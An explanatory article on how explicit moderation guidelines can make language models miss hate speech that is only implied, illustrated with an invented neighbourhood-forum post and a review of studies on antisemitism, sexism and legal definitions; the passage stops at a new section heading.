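# Over-literal reading by language models: how explicit guidelines can make them miss hostility that a text only implies

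## What over-literal reading means

Over-literal reading is a fault in how some language models apply written rules. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of writing to produce text in reply to text. Companies and researchers often give one a guideline, such as a platform's policy, a legal definition or a study's codebook, and ask whether a post breaks it. A model that reads over-literally compares the post's wording with the guideline's criteria, finds no match, and misses what the post conveys as a whole. This matters a good deal for hate speech, because authors who don't want their posts removed have good reason to avoid the listed words.

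"Over-literal reading" is a description, not an established technical term. Researchers usually use the term "implicit hate" for hostility that a reader must infer because no single phrase states it. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), current models flag explicit hate relatively well but have far more difficulty with implicit hate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) explains that a detector has to recover the latent meaning or the target of such a post. It cannot rely only on surface cues, which are words and phrases, such as slurs, that signal hostility whatever the text as a whole means. A model may miss implied hostility even with no guideline in its prompt, so the effect of a guideline has to be considered separately.

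### An invented example

Suppose that a resident writes on a neighbourhood forum:

> The bike shed on Mill Street stopped being safe the month the refugee families moved in. I'm sure it's a coincidence.

The forum's guideline requires moderators to flag posts that are hostile to people because of their origin. It lists four signs of such hostility: a slur, a threat, a call for exclusion, and a dehumanising comparison. A model checks the post for each sign, finds none, and lets the post through. But a reader who knows how people talk on such forums will see that the author is accusing refugees of theft.

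The model in this story also shows compartmentalised reasoning, meaning it judges each criterion separately and never combines the partial findings. Over-literal reading and compartmentalised reasoning can each occur without the other. A model could weigh all four criteria at once and still look only at the wording, or it could judge them one at a time and consider what the author is hinting at for each.

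### What a guideline does to a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, from which it learns much about how people write, including how they write unpleasantly. They then train it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and a reward for answers that human raters or other models prefer. Some developers derive part of that reward from written rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers sample individual rules from a longer document, a judge model assesses an answer against each, and the verdicts are combined into one reward. The model under training receives only the reward and not the judge's reasoning, so this arrangement does not necessarily teach it to check rules one by one.

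A guideline in the prompt, by contrast, is text that the model processes together with the post. It makes some answers more likely but leaves the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, unchanged. Platforms already moderate by written policies, and a policy can be put directly into the prompt, as in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025). The model keeps what it had already learned about hostility, but when asked to apply the guideline, it may give more weight to what the guideline lists.

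According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's account of the document that sets out how its models should behave, models should prioritise both the letter and the spirit of higher-authority instructions when instructions conflict. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to documents of this kind, reproduces the fuller rule, which requires an assistant to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. But the rule also forbids the assistant to pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor imply, and these two requirements favour different decisions on the Mill Street post. A forum owner who wants hostile posts flagged, and who lists four signs of hostility as a help, presumably wants this one caught, but if the owner has deliberately limited removals to four grounds, a model that flags the post oversteps its instructions.

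### How a text conveys more than it states

H. P. Grice coined the term implicature for cases in which a speaker means one thing by saying another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. She means that she is not going, but her sentence does not mean that. Alan has to infer it from her words, his question, the assumption that she is answering it, and the background knowledge that going to a party is not work. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same sentence would have conveyed something else. Ironic remarks, such as "I'm sure it's a coincidence," also work this way.

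A presupposition is information that a speaker marks as taken for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists "stop" among the words that trigger one. Someone who says that China has stopped stockpiling metals takes it for granted that China used to stockpile them. Unlike implicatures, presuppositions typically survive when the speaker turns the sentence into a question or a denial, so "Did the shed stop being safe?" still presupposes that the shed was once safe. The Mill Street post presupposes, without arguing, that things were fine before the refugees came. A reader who disputes the rest of the post may well leave that assumption unchallenged.

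Speakers can use such devices to insinuate. In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes an insinuating speaker as uttering a sentence with an innocuous encoded message, L, to communicate an unstated and risky message, Q. One of her examples, from a 1926 newspaper report, is of bank robbers who asked a cashier whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything broke up his nice little family. In the Mill Street example, L is that two things happened in the same month, and Q is that refugees steal bicycles. If challenged about Q, the speaker can claim to have meant only L, and this works even when everybody involved knows that the speaker meant Q.

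It does not always work, though. Camp argues that liability, in conversation and in law, depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the utterance in its context. That standard is close to an overall reading, which is a judgement of what the whole text conveys to a reader who knows the context.

There is some direct evidence that the hostility lies in what readers infer and not in the words. Allein, Truşcǎ and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, took 2,018 sentences from a Reddit debating forum, each of which implied something about a person's character, and had at least five crowd workers write out what they understood by each one. A standard toxicity tool then found toxicity in the written-out interpretations that it had not flagged in the original sentences. The interpretations also differed between readers and sometimes contradicted each other.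 An overall reading is therefore a judgement on which people can disagree, and some of the toxicity may come from the reader.

### Two decision rules

To compare checking criteria with reading the post as a whole, let c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ be scores between 0 and 1 for how well the post fits each criterion, r a score for the overall reading, and t the threshold for flagging.

- Any-criterion rule: flag if max(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄) ≥ t
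- Overall-reading rule: flag if r ≥ t

Say that the Mill Street post scores 0.2 for a slur, 0.1 for a threat, 0.3 for a call for exclusion and 0.2 for a dehumanising comparison, with t at 0.5. The highest score is 0.3, so the any-criterion rule passes the post. The overall reading scores 0.8, so the overall-reading rule flags it. (That the four criterion scores also add up to 0.8 is an accident of the numbers.)

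Pooling the criterion scores instead of taking the highest corrects for compartmentalised reasoning, which discards weak signals. If we treat the scores as independent probabilities, the chance that at least one criterion holds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.60, which puts the post over the threshold. Pooling does not help with a post so carefully worded that all four scores are zero, because the pooled score is also zero, even though the post as a whole may still score 0.8.

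Liao and colleagues use the same maximum to define consistency. They code a judge's verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for "unsure" and 0 for none, and count the judge as consistent when its verdict on a whole set of rules equals its highest verdict on any single rule. Across six judge models and 57 rules for the behaviour of AI assistants, the judges were more lenient when given the whole set at once than when they judged each rule in a separate call, so rule-by-rule checking is not always the more lenient method. However, the judges were applying listed rules in both conditions, so the study did not test an overall reading.

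Work with human judges also supports the distinction between the two decision rules. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes, including a dress code and a comment policy for an online forum, each with three prohibited features. One group of participants ticked which features they saw, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. Another group saw the code itself and said whether the item broke it. The first group's answers produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is a holistic process that does not divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. The error is the opposite of the one on Mill Street, partly because a violation of their codes depended entirely on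 the listed features, so no item could break a code by implication alone.

The any-criterion rule can also flag too much, and this error also comes from reading too literally. For example, one of the refugee mothers might quote on the forum a slur that a neighbour shouted at her and ask where to report it. If the slur criterion scores 0.9 and the overall reading 0.1, the any-criterion rule removes her complaint, even though it leaves the insinuation up.

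### Three causes of a miss

When a model passes the Mill Street post, any of three different things may have happened, and the verdict "no violation" alone does not show which.

The model may not grasp the implication. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes many models as falling back on literal interpretations when meaning depends on context. Earlier comparisons reviewed in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) also found that models relied on literal meaning more than people did. But such a failure does not always mean that the model lacks the ability. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), one small open model scored 0.47 on irony with a plain prompt and 0.70 when the prompt also included Grice's theory, though its score on conversational maxims barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.51. Models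 of that size are far behind the strongest ones of 2026, so these scores don't show how often a leading model would miss the point of the Mill Street post.

Alternatively, the model can identify the implication but finds no criterion that covers it. It would correctly describe the author's view of the refugees if asked, but when asked whether the post breaks the guideline, it looks for a slur, a threat, a call for exclusion or a dehumanising comparison and reports that there is none. This is the purest form of over-literal reading, because the guideline, or the way the model applies it, causes the miss. The model applies only the list of signs and ignores the general instruction to flag hostile posts.

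The evidence seldom distinguishes over-literal reading from a failure of comprehension. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, had models apply written rubric items to counselling dialogues, including 36 cases in which the client made an exception to the rule clear only indirectly. Between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model. Those figures would include both models that missed the hint and models that noticed it but held to the wording. The intended readings also came from the language model that wrote the test items, and no human checked them. In an example from *SMARTER* (2025), a model cleared a post that human labellers had marked as implicit hate, explaining that it contained no negative or discriminatory language about any specific group. That explanation is consistent with either missing the implied hostility or looking only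 for explicit hostility.

A model that clears a hostile post may also be reading the guideline correctly. If the forum's guideline said that moderators may flag a post only if it meets one of the four criteria, the Mill Street post would comply. It would still be hostile, but the fault would lie in a guideline gap: a hostile text that the guideline, correctly read, does not cover. Such texts are common enough that *SoftHateBench* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to policy-compliant hostility. Better drafting cannot close every gap. Guidelines that settle every possible entry are an ideal that drafters can only approximate, as *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) points out, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. Drafters often do not make clear whether their list of criteria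 is exhaustive, so in many real cases it is debatable whether the guideline has a gap or the model has read it too literally.

### Measuring misses, and deciding what counts as one

Studies of the problem mostly report recall, precision and F1. Take 100 posts, of which 20 are truly hostile. A model flags 10, and 8 of those are among the hostile 20. Recall is the share of truly hostile posts that the model flags, 8 out of 20, or 0.40. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly hostile, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines them:

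F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.80 × 0.40) ÷ (0.80 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53

The model also gets 86 of the 100 posts right, including the 78 harmless ones it passes, so its accuracy looks respectable even though it misses 12 of the 20 hostile posts. Even recall can hide the difference between explicit and implied hostility. Suppose 10 of the hostile posts contain a slur or a threat and the other 10 only insinuate. A model that catches 8 of the explicit posts and none of the insinuations has an overall recall of 0.40, but its recall is 0.80 on explicit hostility and zero on implied hostility.

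All of these numbers depend on someone having decided which posts are "truly hostile", and there are two ways of asking people to decide. In prescriptive annotation, the annotators (the people who label the data) apply a guideline and set their own opinions aside. In descriptive annotation they give their own judgement. The terms are from Röttger and colleagues, who tried both on the same 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators in three groups of 20. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Annotators who said whether they personally found a post hateful reached 0.20. Those who applied detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A third group, with only a short definition of hate speech, reached 0.15, so it was the detail that produced the agreement and not the mere request to apply criteria. (Balagopalan and colleagues use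 "descriptive" in another sense, for labels that record factual features.)

High agreement shows that people can apply a guideline consistently, but not that the guideline catches implied hostility. For example, 20 annotators could all agree that the Mill Street post meets none of the four criteria. The choice of labels can therefore make a model look over-literal or hide that it is. If researchers instruct a model to apply a closed list of criteria and then score it against descriptive labels, every hostile post that the list doesn't cover counts as a miss, and the model looks over-literal even though it followed its instructions. If they score it against prescriptive labels from annotators who read the list just as narrowly, insinuations count as harmless and the model's recall looks excellent. Röttger and colleagues found that most datasets up to 2021 had committed to neither approach,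 so low recall on such data could mean either that the model misread the guideline or that the annotators were not using it.

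## Experiments that change how much of the guideline the model sees

If an explicit guideline makes a model miss implied hostility, removing the guideline should help it catch some of the posts it missed. Researchers test this by keeping the model and posts the same and changing only the prompt, which may contain no definition of hate speech, a short one, or a full guideline. If a model flags the Mill Street post when asked only whether it is hostile to refugees, but lets it through when the prompt also contains the forum's four criteria, it can evidently pick up the insinuation. If it lets the post through under both prompts, it may not have understood the post.

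However, most studies report one score for a whole dataset and don't show which posts the model classified differently. F1 can rise even when the model misses more hostile posts. Suppose a collection includes 100 hostile posts. Without a guideline, a model flags 80 of them along with 80 harmless posts, for an F1 of 0.62. With a guideline, it flags 60 hostile posts and 30 harmless ones, and F1 rises to 0.63 even though the number of missed hostile posts doubles from 20 to 40.

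### Eight models and one definition of antisemitism

Jay Patel, Hrudayangam Mehta and Jeremy Blackburn ran a detailed experiment of this kind in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*. They gave 11,315 English-language tweets from 2019 to 2023 to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Human annotators had marked 1,953 of the tweets, or 17%, as antisemitic.

Annotators and models worked from the same guideline, the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA). Its two-sentence core describes antisemitism as a perception of Jews that may be expressed as hatred towards them. Eleven examples follow, such as alleging that Jews control the media or holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does. Critics have objected on free-speech grounds to some of the examples about Israel. Under the guideline, the examples depend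 on the overall context and are not exhaustive, so a model that treats them as a complete list has misread it.

Patel and colleagues compared five prompts:

- the bare question, with no definition
- the two-sentence definition
- the full guideline, including the examples
- the full guideline plus the phrase "Let's think step by step", which is meant to produce a chain of thought, or reasoning that the model writes out before its answer
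- the full guideline plus five specific steps, a prompt they call Guided-CoT

In the five steps, the model must break the post into parts and explain what each conveys; look for sarcasm, criticism, quotation, news reporting and coded language; check whether the author promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it; assess whether the post might fit the IHRA definition and examples; and decide whether the author's stance is favourable to Jews.

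They also varied the decoding method, which is how a program picks each next word from the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, so the researchers averaged five runs. For self-consistency, they ran each post 30 times and took the majority verdict.

With greedy decoding, adding the two-sentence definition to the bare question left most models unchanged or slightly worse, though one, QwQ 32B, gained 0.03 in F1. Adding the examples then helped most models but lowered the scores of Llama 8B and Mistral 24B under all three decoding methods. The step-by-step phrase had mixed effects. Guided-CoT was the most reliable improvement. With majority voting, it beat the plain step-by-step prompt by 0.03 to 0.13 in all six models that the researchers kept for that comparison, having dropped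 the two Gemma models, which flagged far too much. The best result was an F1 of 0.66 from Llama 70B, 0.09 above its score with the full guideline and no steps. On an earlier version of the dataset, the same model and prompt reached 0.73, compared with a published 0.70 for a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained specifically for the task.

The longer guideline did not make detection worse for most of these models, which counts against any general claim that explicit guidelines do. The two exceptions, Llama 8B and Mistral 24B, are hard to explain. Neither mentioned the IHRA when Patel and colleagues asked each model to define antisemitism, and the researchers suggest that their training data may have included less of the IHRA definition. But a DeepSeek model did not mention the IHRA either, and its detection did not get worse.

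The greedy comparison also leaves out about a quarter of the tweets, because the researchers kept only the 8,555 on which every model gave a clear yes or no. On the rest, at least one model refused to answer, ran out of space or gave a verdict such as "ambiguous". Llama 8B, for instance, sometimes refused as if it had been asked to write antisemitic posts. The tweets judged "ambiguous" may well include many whose hostility is only implied.

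### The step that checked the definition

To find out which of the five steps mattered, Patel and colleagues removed them one at a time and compared F1 on 10,442 tweets. F1 fell when they removed the step on sarcasm and quotation, the step on the author's purpose, or the step on the author's stance, all of which direct the model towards an overall reading. Removing the step that breaks the post into parts made little difference except for Mistral 8B, whose F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44.

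Removing the step that checks the post against the IHRA definition may have improved most models. Of the study's results, this one looks most like over-literal reading, since it suggests that comparing a post with listed examples can distract a model from what the post's author means. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers removed only a reminder of the guideline. The full guideline stayed in the prompt throughout, and the question still included the instruction to classify the post by the IHRA's definition.

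The gain could also have come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses. At this step, the model only has to judge whether a post "potentially aligns" with the definition, which encourages loose matching. One sample response in the paper concerns a tweet that mocks conspiracy theorists by pretending to be shocked that the financier George Soros might not control all Jews. Llama 70B mentions the sarcasm at the second step, but at the fourth it matches the reference to Soros to the IHRA's example about Jewish conspiracies and flags the tweet. This overly literal reading produces a false alarm, like the one about the refugee mother who quotes a slur to report it.

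### Errors that all eight models shared

False alarms of this kind were common. Under Guided-CoT, all eight models gave the same wrong answer on 260 tweets, which two of the researchers sorted by hand. The largest group, 28%, involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes. Another 25% were quotations or news reports, 21% were opinions, 8% were context mismatches, and sarcasm and religious discussion made up 6% each. Most of the false alarms were in the first group. The models flagged a tweet in which a typo turned "likes" into a slur for Jews, and another about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the same slur. Both errors come from surface cues, and a reader who understood the sentence would not make them.

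Most of the shared misses were quotations or news reports, and some of them are not clearly the models' fault. The annotators could open links and look at images, replies and comments, while the models received only the tweet's text. In some cases a model's explanation included a request for more context, and the researchers agreed that nobody could judge the tweet without it, even though the official label was "antisemitic". A model cannot interpret a tweet as a whole when part of it is missing, so these cases are not evidence for or against literalism.

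Patel and colleagues also measured how much the models' written explanations differed. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the distance between the responses of every pair of models. A model's divergence is the average of its median distances to the seven others:

divergence(A) = (1/7) × Σ median distance(A, n), summed over the other models n

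A divergence of 0 means identical responses and 1 means very different ones. Divergence ran from 0.11 to 0.20 with the full guideline alone and from 0.17 to 0.38 with Guided-CoT. The researchers also tested, within each model, whether explanations for flagged tweets varied among themselves as much as those for passed tweets. The amount of variation differed significantly between the two groups in seven of the eight models with the full guideline alone, but in only three with Guided-CoT. The researchers take the greater uniformity as a sign that the models were keeping to the guideline, whether or not they reached the right answer. But a prompt that imposes the same five steps on every answer would make the answers look alike anyway, and similarity between two explanations does not show that either is faithful.

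### Taking a definition apart

The IHRA guideline is a single document, so the antisemitism experiment could not show which parts helped or hurt. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) built definitions from interchangeable parts. They collected 20 definitions from research papers, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and found 14 elements in them, such as the target of the hostility, its possible consequences, and exceptions. Their base definition describes hate speech as content that conveys malevolent intentions towards a group or individual because of characteristics attributed to the group. They could add other elements to this base in fixed wording.

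Two of those elements are directly relevant to over-literal reading. One is a list of hostile acts: statements of inferiority, aversion, cursing, calls for exclusion, threats, harassment and violence. This list closely resembles the neighbourhood forum's four criteria. The other is a clause under which hate speech can be implicit and can use irony, stereotypes or misinformation.

Melis and colleagues tried the definitions on three fairly small models and three datasets of 3,901 texts each: HateCheck (synthetic test sentences), Learning from the Worst (difficult cases that people produced with a model in the loop) and Measuring Hate Speech (real social media comments). All the prompts were zero-shot, meaning they stated the task but gave no labelled examples. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. In the table, the "longer definition" is the definition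 that had worked best for that model and dataset, plus a list of protected characteristics.

| Model and dataset | No definition | Base definition | Base plus list of hostile acts | Longer definition | Longer definition plus implicit clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, HateCheck | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3 8B, Learning from the Worst | 0.721 | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.730 |
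| Llama-3 8B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.759 | 0.707 | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.715 |
| Mistral 7B, HateCheck | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.807 |
| Mistral 7B, Learning from the Worst | 0.561 | 0.558 | 0.547 | 0.561 | 0.610 |
| Mistral 7B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.791 | 0.758 | 0.761 | 0.779 | 0.782 |
| Flan-T5, HateCheck | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Flan-T5, Learning from the Worst | 0.610 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.633 |
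| Flan-T5, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.749 |

Adding the list of hostile acts to the base definition lowered the score in five of the nine rows and raised it in four, and the largest change in either direction was 0.025. If such lists reliably caused over-literal reading, the pattern would probably be clearer, although a model could miss more implied hostility without a drop in macro F1, as described above.

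The three models also made different kinds of errors. Llama-3 already flagged too many harmless texts, and any definition made it flag more of them while missing fewer hateful ones. Its drop on HateCheck, from 0.848 to 0.800, therefore comes from false alarms, the opposite of what happens on Mill Street. Mistral's results fit over-literal reading better. It tended to miss hateful texts, and in the main set of trials its HateCheck score fell as the definition got longer, with a correlation of −0.96. It was also the only model that gained clearly from the implicit clause, by 0.039 on HateCheck and 0.049 on Learning from the Worst, while Flan-T5's scores hardly changed. A reminder that hostility can be indirect should help a model that reads too literally but do little for one that already flags too much, and Llama-3's scores fell by between 0.013 and 0.023 with the clause.

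An exception clause, which stated that attacks on a person's character or opinions are not hate speech, had the opposite effect on Mistral. Errors on harmless texts that look hateful fell from 35% to 23%, but errors on a class of special hate cases rose from 19% to 29%. (The paper prints the same 29% for a second class of hateful texts, so the exact figure may be a slip.)

### Who writes the definition, and how

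Reuver, Sen and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism*. Nine researchers who study sexism each wrote a definition, chose the best of several that GPT-3.5 had generated for them, and edited one to make a joint version. GPT-4o then used each of the 27 definitions to classify 2,500 texts from five datasets. Average macro F1 was 0.53 with the experts' own definitions, 0.77 with GPT-3.5's and 0.76 with the joint ones. On sexist texts alone, the figures were 0.50, 0.74 and 0.74.

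The experts' definitions differed from the others in length as well as authorship, so the result doesn't show that expertise makes definitions worse. They averaged 34 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 120 for the model's and 111 for the joint ones. If anything, the result suggests that GPT-4o did better with more guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that detail encourages literalism. GPT-4o could also answer "don't know", so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it called sexist texts harmless. The gap in scores also varied between datasets. On one, all three kinds of definition scored between 0.81 and 0.83, while on a set of Reddit posts the experts' definitions scored 0.40 and the model's 0.62. Every prompt included a definition, so the experiment compares definitions only with one another.

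Even definitions with the same content can produce different scores. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a study from the music service Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) use that term for putting a moderation policy directly into a model's prompt. Platforms have usually had people label posts according to the policy and then trained a detector on the labels. The new method lets a platform change its policy by editing text, but it also makes the outcome depend on the wording.

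Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 2,115 user requests for playlists and descriptions of policy categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. They rewrote the descriptions in several styles while keeping the meaning nearly the same. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. When they added information, such as further facts and examples, average accuracy rose, though more in some categories than in others. Extra words can therefore lower accuracy while extra information raises it, and a study that compares a "short" guideline with a "long" one usually changes both.

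Two of their versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy, at 0.789 and 0.790. Yet the model gave different answers to some of the same requests, so the platform would have removed different content depending on which version it used. Wording also varied in the modular experiment. For Measuring Hate Speech, the dataset's own definition has the same elements as the base definition of Melis and colleagues but is worded differently. Llama-3 scored 0.742 with one and 0.707 with the other. That gap is larger than any of the nine changes from adding the list of hostile acts, so those changes may reflect wording as much as content.

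### Reports of antisemitic incidents

The clearest case of a definition lowering recall comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026). The models read short reports of events, not the hostile posts themselves. One collection of reports came from the AMCHA Initiative, a non-profit that records antisemitism on American campuses, and another from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL). The organisations had judged every incident in these two collections antisemitic, so a model's recall is the share of reports it flagged. To measure false alarms, the researchers also had GPT-4o write reports of harmless events, such as a Passover meal.

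With one prompt, the models were asked only whether the event was antisemitic and of what kind. Another prompt added a one-sentence definition of antisemitism and a short description of each category. On the ADL reports, GPT-4o's recall fell from 97.6% to 90.8% when the prompt included the definitions, which is about 417 misses instead of 107 across 4,522 reports. On the AMCHA reports, its recall barely changed, from 93.6% to 93.8%. Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2 3B also kept nearly the same recall, but its false alarm rate on the harmless reports rose from 1.6% to 13.4%.

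The drop on the ADL reports may be related to the vandalism category. When GPT-4o sorted the reports into harassment, vandalism and assault, adding the definitions cut its F1 for vandalism from 91% to 72%, while its F1 for assault stayed about the same. Halevy and colleagues summarise the vandalism category as property damage with evidence of antisemitic intent or impact. A model that applied such a description strictly might not flag a one-sentence report of a damaged synagogue because the report didn't mention a motive. That would be over-literal reading, but this explanation is a guess.

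Definitions helped, however, when GPT-4o had to name the specific type of antisemitism in the AMCHA reports. For types that consist mainly of speech, overall F1 rose from 56% to 67%. F1 rose from 62% to 75% for historical tropes, which often work by allusion, and from 57% to 74% for genocidal expression. Definitions did not help with physical acts, for which labelled examples worked better. The paper opens with an incident that GPT-4o failed to recognise as antisemitic until the prompt defined the types of harm. Definitions can evidently help a model interpret allusions, although they can also cause it to miss them. The task differs from moderation, though, because a report often explains the background that a hostile post leaves out.

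### Guidelines taken from the law

In "Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?" (2025), Florian Ludwig, Torsten Zesch and Frederike Zufall tested how much law a prompt should contain, using Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which makes incitement to hatred a crime. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) summarise the study in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*. The prompts ranged from the section's title alone, which left the model to rely on what it already knew, through the exact or simplified wording of the law, to a list of subtasks. According to the summary, models did better with the more abstract prompts than with the more concrete ones, but they remained well behind legal experts and could barely match laypeople who followed an annotation scheme.

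Gnadt and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar range of prompts on sections 185 to 187, which cover insult and defamation, so the evidence that detail makes models too literal is mixed. They tested four open models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant. Average macro F1 was 0.53 with only the titles of the sections, 0.57 with a description of the offences, 0.56 with all six steps of the legal test in one prompt, and 0.59 with a separate call to the model for each step.

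The two results concern different offences and different models, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Gnadt and colleagues also included eight labelled example tweets in most of the runs behind their averages, and examples helped every model. They conclude that the best way to present the law depends on the model. Their strongest model, Gemma-4 26B, averaged 0.72 with all the steps in one prompt and 0.69 with separate calls. That difference is compatible with compartmentalised reasoning hurting performance, though the other three models did best with separate calls. An earlier paper, *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020), found that breaking a legal test into parts allowed even laypeople to label posts consistently.

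Laws also show how large a guideline gap can be. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) took 100 tweets that crowd workers had labelled hateful and asked three people with training in law or criminology whether each was open to prosecution. All three said yes for only 4 tweets under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under UK law, and all three said no for 48, 58 and 59 respectively. This was mainly because a post has to incite violence to be prosecutable, and most of these did not clearly do so. A model that applied the law correctly would leave most of the 100 tweets unflagged, and would appear to miss hate speech if it were scored against the crowd workers' labels.

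The experts also disagreed with one another, for example about a tweet that called for deporting "them all" and added a hashtag about building a wall. Two thought the wording did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the date, the political climate and the allusion to the border with Mexico, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues treat neither view as wrong. They recommend that guidelines specify whether annotators may use such background knowledge, and a prompt for a model would need to specify this too.

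### Whether the models use the guideline at all

All of this assumes that the guideline influences the verdict. A rival explanation is that models mostly judge by the idea of hate speech they absorbed in training, which researchers sometimes call an internalised prior, and that the guideline in the prompt changes little. On this account, a model that misses the hostility in the Mill Street post does so because its own idea of hate speech centres on slurs and threats. It has hardly used the four criteria, rather than taking them too literally.

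To put the two explanations side by side, let p be the score that the model would give a post without any guideline, g the score for how well the post fits the listed criteria, and w the weight that the model gives the criteria:

flag if (1 − w) × p + w × g ≥ t

Suppose p is 0.8 for the Mill Street post, g is 0.3 and the threshold t is 0.5. The model flags the post if w is 0.6 or less and passes it if w is higher, so over-literal reading requires a large w. If internalised priors explain the verdicts, w is close to zero and only a low p can cause a miss.

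Several results point to a small w. In the antisemitism experiment, the two-sentence definition hardly changed most models' scores. Mistral 7B did slightly better with a definition of merely offensive language than with the base definition of hate speech, even though the former did not require the hostility to concern a group's characteristics. Melis and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in concept of hate speech is close to offensiveness in general. Llama-3 did best with no definition on two of three datasets, though on HateCheck this may be because the test sentences were in its training data.

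A stronger test is to change the guideline so that the correct answers change too. Korre and colleagues came close to this because the three countries' laws cover different things; the Italian law, for example, leaves out gender. Their experts agreed with one another much less under Greek law than under Italian or UK law, but the models' performance did not necessarily follow that pattern. The researchers suggest that models may have their own biases. The support for this is weak because the study used only 100 tweets, and the experts unanimously considered very few of them prosecutable.

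Other results rule out a w of zero, at least for some models. GPT-4o gave very different verdicts with the nine experts' definitions and the model-written ones, and its misses on the ADL reports roughly quadrupled when it was given definitions. GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model that Gnadt and colleagues also tried, scored 0.44 with only the titles of the German offences and 0.72 with separate steps and examples, although the examples may account for part of that gain. The two Spotify prompts produced different answers with equal accuracy, so an unchanged average does not show that a model has ignored the guideline. The weight a model gives the guideline seems to vary with the model and the task, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover every miss.

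### A stricter threshold or a literal reading

When a guideline clearly lowers recall, as in the ADL reports, the model may have become more cautious rather than more literal. A prompt full of legal or technical definitions can lead the model to treat the matter as serious and flag a post only when it is sure.

Suppose a second resident writes on the forum, "I'd rather they housed the refugees in some other town." The model scores this post 0.6 overall and 0.7 as a call for exclusion. It scores the Mill Street post 0.8 overall but no more than 0.3 on any criterion. Without a guideline, and with a threshold of 0.5 on the overall score, the model flags both posts.

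After the forum owner adds the guideline, the model flags only one of the two hostile posts. If it has become more cautious and raised its threshold to 0.7, it misses the second resident's post. If it has switched to checking criteria, it misses the insinuation instead. Recall falls from 1.0 to 0.5 either way.

Recall can change a lot just because a model becomes more or less cautious about flagging. With its best prompt, Gemma-4 E4B, the smallest model in the German defamation study, caught 62% of the criminally relevant tweets, and 34% of its flags were correct. After Gnadt and colleagues trained the same model on labelled tweets, it caught 43%, but 70% of its flags were correct. These figures don't suggest that the training made the model read more literally.

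Measuring precision as well as recall helps only a little, because a more cautious model and a model that flags only clear matches to a criterion should both raise fewer false alarms. On the harmless reports in the study by Halevy and colleagues, GPT-4o raised no false alarms with or without definitions, so adding definitions could not have reduced them, even if it made the model more cautious. Telling the two explanations apart requires posts already sorted by whether their hostility is stated or implied.

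## Benchmarks that separate the criteria from the implied meaning

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts with agreed answers that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks for harmful content usually give each text one label, even when the underlying guideline has several criteria, so a model can score well without applying any of them properly. Two benchmarks from 2026 are more useful here. One has models judge the same text under separate criteria, and the other presents the same hostility first openly and then only by implication.

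### Three criteria for one text

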